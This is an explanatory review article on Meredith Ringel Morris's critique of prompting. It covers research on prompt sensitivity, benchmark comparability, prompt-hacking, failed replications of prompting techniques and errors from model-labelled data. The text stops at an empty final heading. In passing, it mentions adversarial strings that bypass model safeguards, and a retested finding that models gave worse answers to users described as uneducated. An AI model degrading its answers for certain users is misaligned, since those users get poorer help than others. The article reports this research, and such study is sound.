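# Meredith Ringel Morris's "Prompting Considered Harmful" and the usability of language models

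## How prompting became the usual interface, and Morris's 2024 case against it

*Prompting Considered Harmful* (2024), a short opinion article by Meredith Ringel Morris, argues that prompting is a poor way to give instructions to generative AI and that the field should phase it out as quickly as possible. Morris says that prompting confuses ordinary users and gives researchers an unreliable basis for experiments and for comparing models. She directs research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind. She took her doctorate at Stanford under Terry Winograd and later worked on interaction and accessibility at Microsoft Research. The article went online in October 2024 (on the 17th, according to DeepMind's listing) and ran in the December issue of *Communications of the ACM*, volume 67, number 12, pages 28 to 30.

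### From test tool to public interface

A prompt is the text or speech a person gives a generative model to say what they want. The word is older than generative models. *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), an essay in *electronic book review*, traces it through the teacher's writing assignment and the command-line cursor to the language model.

A large language model continues text. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The prompt is the part of the text that the user supplies. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probabilities also depend on the whole input, including punctuation, so a difference that a human reader would ignore may change the answer. *Prompting as Scientific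 Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) gives the example of a comma that looks meaningless to a person but tended to accompany correct answers to mathematics problems in the model's training data.

Engineers learned to exploit this behaviour before the public encountered it. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers got GPT-2 to summarise a passage by adding "TL;DR" to the end, because those letters often precede a summary online. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 and opened to outside developers in a test version that June, extended the technique to many tasks. A user could write out a few examples of a task, such as French words with their English translations, and the model would continue the pattern without any retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2022 they found that adding "let's think step by step" to a problem raised models' scores in mathematics. Holtzman and Tan stress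 that people made these discoveries by trying inputs and observing the outputs, which fits Morris's description of early prompting as a "test and debugging interface" for machine-learning engineers.

Trying and refining prompts until a model gives the desired output became known as prompt engineering. In September 2022, *How to Prompt?* described this skill as mostly trial and error. Advice circulated on blogs and forums, but little of it had been turned into tools for people without technical training. By then, the general public could already type prompts into image generators such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two months later it had 100 million monthly users. Its developers had used human feedback to train the underlying model to follow instructions. Users still typed into a text box, but they could now ask for what they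 wanted instead of writing the opening of a document for the model to complete, as earlier models required. According to Holtzman and Tan, this training automated what people had previously done by hand with good prompts.

A small industry grew up around prompting. Stetskov (2026), in *Nobody Remembers the Last Future*, recalls that in early 2023 the AI company Anthropic advertised a prompt engineering job paying up to $335,000 a year, and that Vanderbilt University's prompt engineering course became the most popular generative AI course of 2023 on the teaching platform Coursera. But by September 2023, Shackell (2023), in *Prompt engineering*, was asking whether the work was the job of the future or a "short-lived fad".

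Morris's title comes from a letter that the same magazine printed in March 1968, in which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against the "go to" statement, an instruction that makes a program jump to another point in its code. Dijkstra (1968), in *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*, wrote that the quality of programmers falls as the density of these statements in their programs rises, and that every higher-level programming language should abolish them. McCann (2017), in *The Great CACM GOTO Argument*, recounts that Dijkstra had called the letter "A Case against the GO TO Statement" and the editor changed the title. Dozens of computing essays have since borrowed the phrase "considered harmful". Dijkstra was willing to exempt machine code, the level closest to the hardware, where specialists work. Morris makes no such exception at first, but her last paragraph lets experts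 keep prompting if they openly acknowledge its shortfalls and compensate for them.

### The complaint on behalf of users

In a footnote, Morris defines prompting as giving a model "pseudo-natural-language" input, which may look like ordinary language but which the model does not interpret as a person would. Both of her examples are prompts for image models. One, "Fairy-tale like mountain scenery", could come from a conversation. The other asks for a white Stratocaster guitar using fragments separated by double colons, a numerical weight, and software settings at the end. Her definition also includes spoken input, so switching from typing to talking is not enough to avoid prompting.

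She then contrasts this with human conversation, in which people work out what others mean from words, tone and setting, and by inferring their thoughts, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. When they are unsure, they ask. With image generators, arcane prompts tend to work better than plain language, and small changes in wording, spelling or punctuation can alter the output substantially even when a person would understand the same request. This is usually called prompt sensitivity, the degree to which a model's output or score changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Morris also cites research on adversarial strings, text that attackers use to bypass a model's safeguards or extract its training data.

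The adversarial research only weakly supports this claim. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes a model fail, so a successful attack shows only that such an input exists. A model could be unaffected by every everyday paraphrase and still be vulnerable to attack. Morris's case against prompting as a public interface depends much more on measurements of ordinary variation, such as swapping one synonym for another, than on the attacks. For ordinary variation, she cites one study, published by Gonen and colleagues in 2023.

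Her point about clarification also needs qualifying. *ChatGPT does not have a user manual. Let's not create one*, a May 2024 post on the education researcher Punya Mishra's website, noted that the search assistant Perplexity already asked users for missing details in its "Pro" mode. Morris's wording allows for this, since she asks for systems "more proactive than today's chatbots". But Perplexity's example suggests that most chatbots' failure to ask such questions was partly a design choice, which developers could change without giving up the text box.

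*Prompting Considered Harmful* cites three signs that users struggle with prompting: a study of non-experts who tried and failed to write good prompts, the appearance of specialist prompt engineers, and PromptBase, a marketplace where customers buy prompts that "purport" to achieve a given result. Morris uses that word because models are random and their makers keep updating them, so a prompt that worked for the seller may not work for the buyer. The marketplace is evidence that some people will pay for help, but not of how many users need it.

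As stronger evidence, Morris notes that DALL-E 3 and Gemini, the latter made by her own employer, sometimes rewrote users' prompts behind the scenes. Developers had evidently concluded that what people typed was often not what the model needed. The practice can equally be seen as progress, because it shifts work from the person to the system, as Morris recommends later in the article. She objects to the secrecy, because users who cannot see or control the rewriting cannot tell whether a disappointing picture came from their own words or from the rewrite.

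### The complaint on behalf of researchers

The second half of the article compares AI research with psychology, where many published results have failed to replicate, often because of p-hacking. P-hacking means trying many analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result. At the conventional threshold of 5 per cent, a test for an effect that does not exist comes out positive one time in twenty. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests of this kind has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one positive result by luck. If the paper reports only that result, readers cannot tell that the other tests were run.

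Morris fears that a "non-negligible portion" of recent AI findings will fail for a related reason, which she calls prompt-hacking. She is explicit that it need not involve bad intent and that researchers may not know they are doing it. The practices she lists are:

- writing dozens or hundreds of prompts to get a desired result, without reporting how many failed or whether the successful ones differed systematically from the failures;
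- not checking whether slight variations in a successful prompt change the result;
- not checking whether the prompt works on other models, on other generations of the same model, or on the same model several times over.

Morris does not estimate how common prompt-hacking is. She proposes replicating key results to find out, so the "replication crisis" is so far a suspicion with a plausible mechanism. Others quickly took up the term. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, repeat her list and apply it to scientists who use language models to analyse data, a somewhat different group from the AI researchers she had in mind. Their advice on using the models for most data analysis, "just don't do it", is also blunter than hers.

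Holtzman and Tan reject the analogy. They argue that a language model on its own is only a probability distribution, and that people can test only the combination of a model, a prompt and a method for picking tokens, much as engineers time a program on particular hardware. In their view, if a better prompt gets a better score, the combination really has that ability, and a researcher who stops at a mediocre prompt has underestimated it. This is a good answer for claims that a model can do something, provided that the researcher confirms the winning prompt on fresh questions, since the best score from a hundred prompts on one small test is partly luck. The answer is weaker for claims that one model is better than another, or that models generally behave in some way, because readers assume that the prompt represents all the reasonable prompts the researcher might have used, and a prompt chosen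 through an unreported search represents them poorly.

Holtzman and Tan also list Morris among critics who want language models to run like traditional computer programs, but she does not ask for that in her article. The first alternative to prompting she names is real conversation, which is very different from using a traditional program.

The problem also affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Two laboratories may report scores on the same benchmark but have presented the questions in different formats. One might show the model several solved examples first, while the other shows none. Part of the difference between their scores then comes from the format. Morris cites work at Stanford on MMLU, a widely used benchmark that covers many academic subjects. She treats the issue as one of safety as well as fairness, because nobody can responsibly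 monitor progress toward powerful AI using scores that are not comparable. Even careful, honest researchers face this problem, since they have to choose some wording for the test.

### What she would put in its place

For research, Morris's remedies are mostly procedural. Conferences and journals could require researchers to report the exact prompts they used, how they produced them, and which others they tried and why they discarded them. She also suggests "prompt pre-registration", in which researchers would publicly fix their hypothesis, method and prompt wording before running a study. The problems she describes in research and in interfaces both come from models' sensitivity to wording, but they need separate fixes. The research measures don't require a new interface, and a new interface would not replace them, since anyone who evaluates a model through sketches or spoken conversation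 must still choose particular sketches or sentences.

She lists many interfaces that could replace prompting for users. The first is true natural-language interfaces, which she writes would have no learning curve and be extremely expressive. She also lists gesture, systems that respond to emotional states, non-invasive brain-computer interfaces and direct manipulation. Direct manipulation means changing something on screen by clicking, dragging or drawing instead of describing the change. She thinks sketching might be faster and more intuitive than text for making and editing images. She and her colleagues had similarly suggested sketches, photographs and sound as inputs for image models in *The Design Space of Generative Models* (2023).

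She then turns to designs that restrict the user. Menus and templates have affordances, visible features that show what a person can do with a system, so people can recognise an option instead of having to recall or invent one, as they must with an empty box. Software could also do some of the work by inferring what the user wants from context, or through mixed-initiative systems, which ask questions or make suggestions as well as follow instructions.

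Morris argues that all of these should let users express their intent, know that the system has understood it, and know that it will carry it out safely and correctly. This is close to what researchers call steerability, which is how well a person can get a model to do what they intend and correct it when it does not. For this reason, Morris considers interface design a component of AI safety that becomes more important as models become more capable.

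Morris anticipates the objection that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities or better, would understand every input perfectly and so make interfaces a temporary concern. She answers that progress toward AGI is "a journey, not a single endpoint", and that better interfaces will help people at each stage. This answer covers the years before AGI arrives. Her own statement of the goal also implies, though she does not spell this out, that even a system that understood perfectly would have to let its user know it had understood before acting on the request.

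### Two readings of the forecast

Morris also expects that "a few years from now" people will look back on prompt-based interfaces as "a fad of the early 2020s". ZDNET used the word "fad" in the headline of its January 2025 report, which the research blog beSpacific excerpted as *Is prompt engineering a 'fad' hindering AI progress?* The headline applied the word to prompt engineering, though Morris had applied it to the interface as a whole.

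Whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as prompting. Morris defines it as input that only resembles natural language. By that definition, prompting ends when models interpret ordinary requests as a person would, even if users still type them into the same box. Researchers could then test the forecast by measuring whether rewording a request without changing its meaning still changes the answer, and whether untrained people still need special skill.

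On the other reading, prompting ends when most people stop writing free-form requests and use menus, drawings, gestures or something else instead. Her phrase "prompt-based interfaces" and her list of alternatives support this reading, and it is probably how most readers understood her. If models got better at understanding English, her forecast could be right on the first reading but would be wrong on this one, because people would have less reason to give up the text box.

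Morris's forecast could hardly come true if prompting is defined more broadly. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024), which appeared the same month as her article, classifies gestures as "visual prompting", so by its definition several of her replacements for prompting are themselves prompts. Holtzman and Tan define prompting as any interaction with a language model in natural language, and they expect people to keep using text to say what they want, whatever future models look like. Programmers also have a stake in prompting's survival. *Prompts are Programs*, a post on the blog of SIGPLAN, the ACM's programming-languages group, treats the prompts inside software as part of that software, with the same requirements for robustness and security. End users may never see those prompts, and the remedy for problems with them is better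 engineering.

Morris's recommendations are also in tension with each other. She praises natural language because it needs no learning, but in the next paragraph she warns that its limitless possibilities may put novices off, since an open-ended system does not reveal what it can do. Both statements can hold only if different people and tasks need different interfaces, and her wording allows this: constrained designs, she says, might suit "some user groups or application scenarios". But in that case, her reasons do not fully support her call to phase out prompting. An expert who wants an unusual result may do better with a blank text box than with any menu. And even perfect language comprehension would not solve the problem for a beginner who does not know what to ask.

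In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, a position paper that first appeared in February 2025, Ibrahim and Cheng repeat Morris's account of prompting as a debugging tool that became the standard interface, and her point that human conversation relies on shared context and non-verbal cues. They conclude that designers should experiment more with other kinds of interface, without giving up the human-like ones. A chat window encourages people to talk as they would to another person, but the best results often need structured and unintuitive input, so they recommend suggested inputs and guided steps that show openly what the system can do. Morris had also listed such designs, but alongside true natural language, which would make the exchange more like a human conversation.

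## How much the wording of a prompt changes a model's answers

On one reading of Morris's forecast, prompting will end when a model responds to two phrasings of the same request as a person would. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same task in several wordings and comparing the results. Some researchers change only the layout of the prompt, while others change the instructions around a question or the question itself. A model can give consistent answers under one kind of change but not another.

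### What researchers knew in 2024

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. They used a set of rules to generate equivalent formats that varied the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing and the numbering style. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and kept the solved examples the same. The median gap between a model's accuracy in its best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions.

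The 76-point difference is an extreme case, but smaller differences were enough to change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format about 14 per cent of the time. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same format does not guarantee a fair test.

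Morris's own example concerned published scores on MMLU. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models using HELM, Stanford's open-source evaluation framework. They gave nearly every model the same instructions and the same five solved examples per subject, and required a single letter as the answer. The resulting scores ranged from 5.0 points below the developers' figures to 1.8 points above. They also criticised Google's comparison of a 90.04 per cent score for Gemini Ultra, obtained with a special step-by-step reasoning method, with a GPT-4 score from a plain five-example prompt. With the plain prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 per cent, below the 86.4 per cent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

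Prompts do not explain all of these gaps, since the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had tested versions of their models that outsiders could not use. But *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, notes that models with higher self-reported scores were more likely to do worse on the Stanford retest. One explanation is that some developers had tuned the prompt format to their own model.

### Correct answers marked wrong

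Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from poor marking. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. The templates kept the questions the same but varied the instructions, the option labels and the way they requested an answer. The researchers marked the answers with the usual automatic rules, then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

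On multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring software often compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and counts the highest as the model's choice, instead of checking a written answer. A model that would have written "The correct answer is B" may give almost no probability to any letter as its first word, so the software compares tiny numbers that have little to do with the answer. For written answers, the software may look for a fixed pattern or count the words shared with a reference answer, so a correct synonym loses marks. A new template can change how a model phrases its answer without changing the answer, and rigid marking records this as a change in ability.

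On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates under automatic marking, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Among the four open models, the correlation averaged 0.30 under automatic marking and 0.92 with the AI judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the automatic rules already recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave similarly stable rankings, so an AI judge is not always needed.

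Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, measured how much the gap between two models' scores changed across five wordings of a prompt. They found that how much the scoring method matters depends on the task. On problems about graphs (networks of points and links), the median change fell from 25 points to 5 when the software read the answer from a final answer line instead of from the first token. On questions about molecules and music, the same correction had almost no effect.

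Some variation remained in Hua and colleagues' data even with better marking. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73 per cent of the questions got the same verdict every time, and the figure fell to 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues treat the 73 per cent as a sign of robustness, but it also means that whether the model was right depended on the template for more than a quarter of the questions. Model rankings on GPQA Diamond were also unstable. With the AI judge, the average correlation between rankings was 0.90 for all seven models but 0.50 for the four open ones, which were closer in ability.

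### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Rewording a prompt can change a model's individual answers without changing its score, for example by turning ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues looked for such changes in more than 20 models on six benchmarks in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026). They reworded the questions themselves, used other models to check that the meaning was unchanged, and confirmed the checks with human annotators, who agreed in 97 to 98 per cent of cases. On MMLU, the typical model answered 37 per cent of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The share was 20 to 24 per cent on two mathematics benchmarks and one test of tool use.

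Some of this variation could come from the randomness with which models pick tokens, so Faghih and colleagues also asked four models the same question repeatedly in the same words. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 per cent for answers to two different wordings. Rewording had a larger effect than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

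The wording of a prompt matters less when the user can check the answer and try again. Suppose a model answers a question correctly for a share *A* of its possible wordings. The chance that it succeeds on all of *k* randomly chosen wordings is *A*ᵏ, and the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ. With *A* at 0.8 and five wordings, it succeeds at least once 99.97 per cent of the time but on all five only 33 per cent of the time. Two models with the same average can therefore suit different jobs. On the tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4 Mini and the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal averages, but GPT-5.4 Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five attempts had to succeed and 6.8 points behind when one success was enough.

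Rewording sometimes lowers average scores as well. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording the problems in MATH-500 took GPT-4.1 from 94.4 to 90.5 per cent and GPT-4o from 79.2 to 78.3. There may also be no wording that is best for every question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) studied four open models and found that a template that helped with one question hurt with another. The paper attributed 54 per cent of the variation in individual results to this interaction between wording and question.

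### Easy tasks, hard tasks and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments were small or did not reason at length before answering. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight models that do reason at length, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The first prompt simply presented the question, the second told the model that it was an expert instructor and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options, and the third asked for a single letter and nothing else. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 per cent, respectively. Ku also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the test ruled out a difference of 2 points or more between any two prompts.

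These prompts differed far more than two paraphrases would, so the result is good evidence that elaborate prompt engineering no longer helps strong models on this kind of test. It is weaker evidence that wording no longer matters, because the test was too easy. GPT-5 missed only about a dozen questions, and a distraction that would make it fail a problem near the limit of its ability may do no harm on an easy one (a ceiling effect). Two small models that scored around 57 and 63 per cent also moved by no more than 1.5 points, but Ku could not rule out a 2-point difference for them. One of the two had swung from 53 to 70 per cent on a separate test of 77 questions, but the swing did not recur on the larger set, which is a reason to distrust large differences found in short tests.

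In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models harder problems and asked them either to reason freely or to set out their reasoning in JSON, a notation with named fields that software can read. On 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 per cent when reasoning freely and 91.0 per cent when using JSON, a difference of seven problems. Chance could explain this loss (p = 0.092). Adding the results from GPQA Diamond, where Opus lost 4.0 points, lowered the p-value to 0.024, though Fan describes this pooled analysis as exploratory. When Opus could think at length before writing the JSON, its AIME score rose to 94.7 per cent.

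Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity, so formatting hurts performance only when a problem uses most of that capacity. The smaller models' results are consistent with this. On hard mathematics, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 62.3 to 34.3 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7 to 52.5. Most of Haiku's drop occurred because its longer answers ran into the output limit, and with four times the room it scored 84.0. The JSON request also adds work as well as changing the wording, and a person solving competition problems might do worse under it too.

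An experiment by Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, comes closer to Morris's complaint. They asked models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words, so using a synonym could not be scored as an error. In the main comparison of eleven models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Negative phrasing does not fully explain the results, because the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain instruction, and in a nine-model comparison a positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered accuracy by 18.2 percentage points. The researchers had turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning and capped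 the length of outputs, so models that can draft and count before answering may do better.

Tests on the models of late 2026 are few, and they disagree. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) covers four versions of a prompt for labelling emotions in text. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna across these versions had a standard deviation of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten test sets. Some of that variation may be random, since 4.6 per cent of the model's answers changed when the researchers ran the same prompts again. In *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of what models invent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings of one creative request. But the wording that gave Opus its highest score also gave Gemini 3.8 Flash its highest. That wording may invite stranger ideas, in which case a human writer would probably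 respond to it too.

### Whether people ignore such changes

Morris's comparison with human conversation assumes that these small differences would not affect people. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving the same altered instructions to paid annotators and five open models. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. For each task, the researchers compared a basic instruction with nine variants. Ten people judged each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

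People's answers changed too. In the offensiveness task, five of the nine variants changed them significantly: reversing the order of the labels, two changes to the set of labels, adding definitions, and asking for a confidence score. In the emotion task, three did: misspelling the labels, replacing them with synonyms, and telling people to be careful. Eight of the 18 comparisons were therefore significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one.

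Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive than models to typing errors and reversed labels, though each of these changes significantly affected people in one of the two tasks. Capitalising the labels produced the clearest contrast, with no significant effect on people in either task but a noticeable effect on several models. Swapping one conjunction for another barely affected the models and had no significant effect on people. All the models were open and dated from 2024 or earlier, and both tasks call for subjective judgement, where people have no firm answer to rely on.

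Morris's assumption holds up better where the task has a definite answer. Human readers in Zhan and colleagues' study could agree unanimously that an instruction required an exact word count, even when models followed differently worded versions of it at very different rates. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with physicians on decisions about what care a patient needs. In one task, rewriting the cases in an uncertain tone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.0 to 86.6 per cent, counting only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Individual physicians may still have changed their minds without changing the majority verdict.

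### Comparing laboratories' scores

When one model scores much higher than another, rewording the questions usually doesn't change which is ahead. In Faghih and colleagues' data, ranking models by their score on the original questions gave almost the same order as ranking them by their average over all wordings. But in 40 of 164 pairs of models whose scores were within three points of each other, the higher-scoring model had fewer questions that it got right under every wording. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence of which model a user can rely on, even if both models were given the same prompt.

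On some tasks, even the ranking of models depends on the wording. When Zhan and colleagues changed their instruction to "Use no word count except N", 24.1 per cent of the model pairs swapped places, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested how five small open models respond when a software tool contradicts what they have memorised. No ranking of the models held under all three wordings of the instructions.

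Tools can add to the problem because a prompt's wording can affect whether a model uses them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open models a program that could answer questions about molecules. When the models had to decide whether to call it, the gap between two models' scores typically changed by 17 points across the five wordings, compared with 2 points when the prompt already contained the program's answer. This increase was no longer detectable on these questions when the models used their built-in format for calling tools, so the choice of test software can affect how stable a comparison looks.

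Testing half the questions in two wordings each takes no more runs than testing all of them in one. Faghih and colleagues found that this estimated a model's average score across wordings about as precisely as a conventional test estimates accuracy, on every benchmark except MATH-500, the smallest. The method also estimates how many answers depend on the wording, which a single score cannot show.

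## Prompt-hacking and the reliability of published research

Morris suggested replicating key results to find out how common prompt-hacking is. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, at the University of Stuttgart, had released a small study of this kind in September 2024, a month before her article went online. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, they retested five published findings that certain additions to a prompt change how well a model reasons.

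### Retesting well-known techniques

Vaugrante and colleagues took 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked every one by hand, because many benchmark questions are ambiguous or wrong. They gave all 750 to six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, with and without each addition.

| Finding | Addition to the prompt | Original result | Retest |
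|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step" | Average accuracy gain of 35.9 per cent | No average change |
| ExpertPrompting | A statement that the model is an expert on the subject | Better GPT-4 answers in 48.5 per cent of cases | Up 1 point, not significant |
| EmotionPrompting | A phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | Relative improvement of 115 per cent | Up 1 point, not significant |
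| Re-Reading | The question, repeated | Average gain of 2.5 to 2.7 per cent | Significant gains on the two Llama 3 models only |
| Sandbagging | A description of the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for uneducated users | No significant difference |

The journal version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), covers seven models, including the older Vicuna and BLOOM. It also adds a sixth technique, which asks the model to rephrase the question before answering. Nearly all the techniques again made no significant difference.

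EmotionPrompting comes closest to what Morris feared. Its inventors tried 11 emotional phrases, and their headline improvement of 115 per cent came from the phrase that worked best. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original paper's results over all the phrases, the improvement shrank to 4.4 per cent on the same group of tasks and 2.6 per cent overall. The inventors had published the numbers needed for this calculation, so they had not hidden their search, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would not have known about it.

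The other failures are harder to interpret. The retest used different questions and mostly newer models, some of which already explained their reasoning without being asked. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters when it was given only the question. Asking it to think step by step lengthened them to 931 but barely changed its accuracy. The instruction may once have helped and later become redundant, but GPT-3.5, which often did not reason unprompted, gained nothing from it either.

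The study was also too small to detect modest effects. If a model answers about 80 per cent of 750 questions correctly, the gain from an addition to the prompt has to be roughly 4 percentage points to be significant in a standard test that treats the two runs as separate samples. Re-Reading's original gain was smaller than that, so the study could have missed a real effect on GPT-3.5. The retest is good evidence against the largest claims, but it cannot show that the small ones were false.

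### Prompting as a way to study models

Holtzman and Tan argue that discoveries made by prompting can last. They point out that in-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning have worked across many families of large models, and that developers later built step-by-step reasoning into training. This is compatible with the Stuttgart results, since users no longer need a special phrase to elicit a technique once developers have trained the model to use it.

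They regard prompting as a behavioural science, in which researchers change what a model reads and observe what it does. In one of their examples, Bubeck and colleagues used prompts in 2023 to look for new abilities in an early version of GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues then used prompts to show that some of these abilities were narrower than they seemed. A model could decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding with it. The model also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. This sensitivity to the input was useful evidence because it suggested that the model relied on what it had seen in training.

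This is a strong defence of prompting as a method of exploration. Holtzman and Tan accept that many people prompt without rigour, and they want higher standards instead of less prompting. On research practice, they are closer to Morris than their criticism of her suggests, because a science of prompting would need the records of failed prompts that she asks for.

Many papers lack more basic information. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 85 articles that used language models in software engineering. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 provided material too incomplete to use. Eight did not identify the model tested. Of 69 studies considered for reproduction, only five were suitable. The researchers partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce the other three. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed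 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences and found at least one of nine recurring faults in every paper. The faults included testing models on material that might have been in their training data and failing to identify the exact model.

Both reviews support Morris's broader worry about shaky foundations, but neither measures prompt-hacking. A study can be impossible to rerun because the researchers lost their code or a company withdrew the model, even if they tried only one prompt.

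### Models as research tools

Most of the remaining evidence is about a different problem from the one Morris raised. Her criticism was of AI research, where the model is what is being studied. The largest experiments test models as research tools for labelling texts in political science, psychology and other fields. The two uses overlap, because AI researchers also use models to grade other models' answers, but one cannot tell from an error rate in social science how many AI papers are wrong.

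Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied this second use in *Large Language Model Hacking*. For example, a political scientist might want to know whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Someone has to label each sentence before a statistical test can compare the parties, and researchers increasingly use a model for this. Baumann and colleagues use the term LLM hacking for a wrong scientific conclusion that results from the model, prompt or settings chosen to label the data. The term covers honest mistakes as well as manipulation.

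The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies in which people had already labelled the texts. Eighteen models labelled the same texts, with five to seven prompts for each task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then divided the texts into pairs of groups, for example by author, by party or by whether a text contained a certain keyword, which gave them 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions.

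GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26 per cent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed its direction 4 per cent of the time. Baumann and colleagues combine these rates as follows:

risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

This measure averages the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. It is about 31 per cent for the best models and 50 per cent for the smallest. Random labels would have given an error rate of 53 per cent, so the smallest models were almost useless for this purpose.

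The 31 per cent is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong, because Baumann and colleagues generated the hypotheses themselves, just over half of them from keyword splits. They also treated the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed. The models date from 2025 or earlier and could write only 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Risk fell as models became more capable, though by less with each increase in size, so current models would probably do better.

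### How accurate labels can give a wrong answer

High accuracy did not prevent these errors. On one task, some labels scored 93 per cent on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Suppose a researcher has two groups of 1,000 film reviews and wants to know whether one group is more positive. With one prompt, a model labels 300 reviews in the first group and 340 in the second as positive. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher reports no significant difference. With a slightly different prompt, the model labels 300 and 350 as positive, which gives a p-value of about 0.017 and a statistically significant difference.

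Only ten labels out of 2,000 have changed. If five of the changes corrected mistakes and five introduced new ones, the two prompts are equally accurate. The comparison between groups can still differ, because it depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. The stable average scores that Hua and colleagues found therefore do not guarantee stable conclusions.

Part of the problem in this example is the significance threshold. The estimated differences, 4 and 5 percentage points, are nearly the same. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about −0.1 to 8.1 points and from 0.9 to 9.1, so a researcher who reported the intervals would report almost the same result with either prompt. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that errors were most common near the threshold, where the rate of false positives approached 70 per cent.

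But they also found wrong conclusions far from the threshold, which a few random mistakes cannot explain. Larger errors can arise when a model's mistakes fall mostly on one group. If the model classifies sarcasm as praise and one group of reviews is more sarcastic, the results will show a difference in positivity that does not exist. Adding more reviews would make the false result look more certain.

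### Deliberate manipulation

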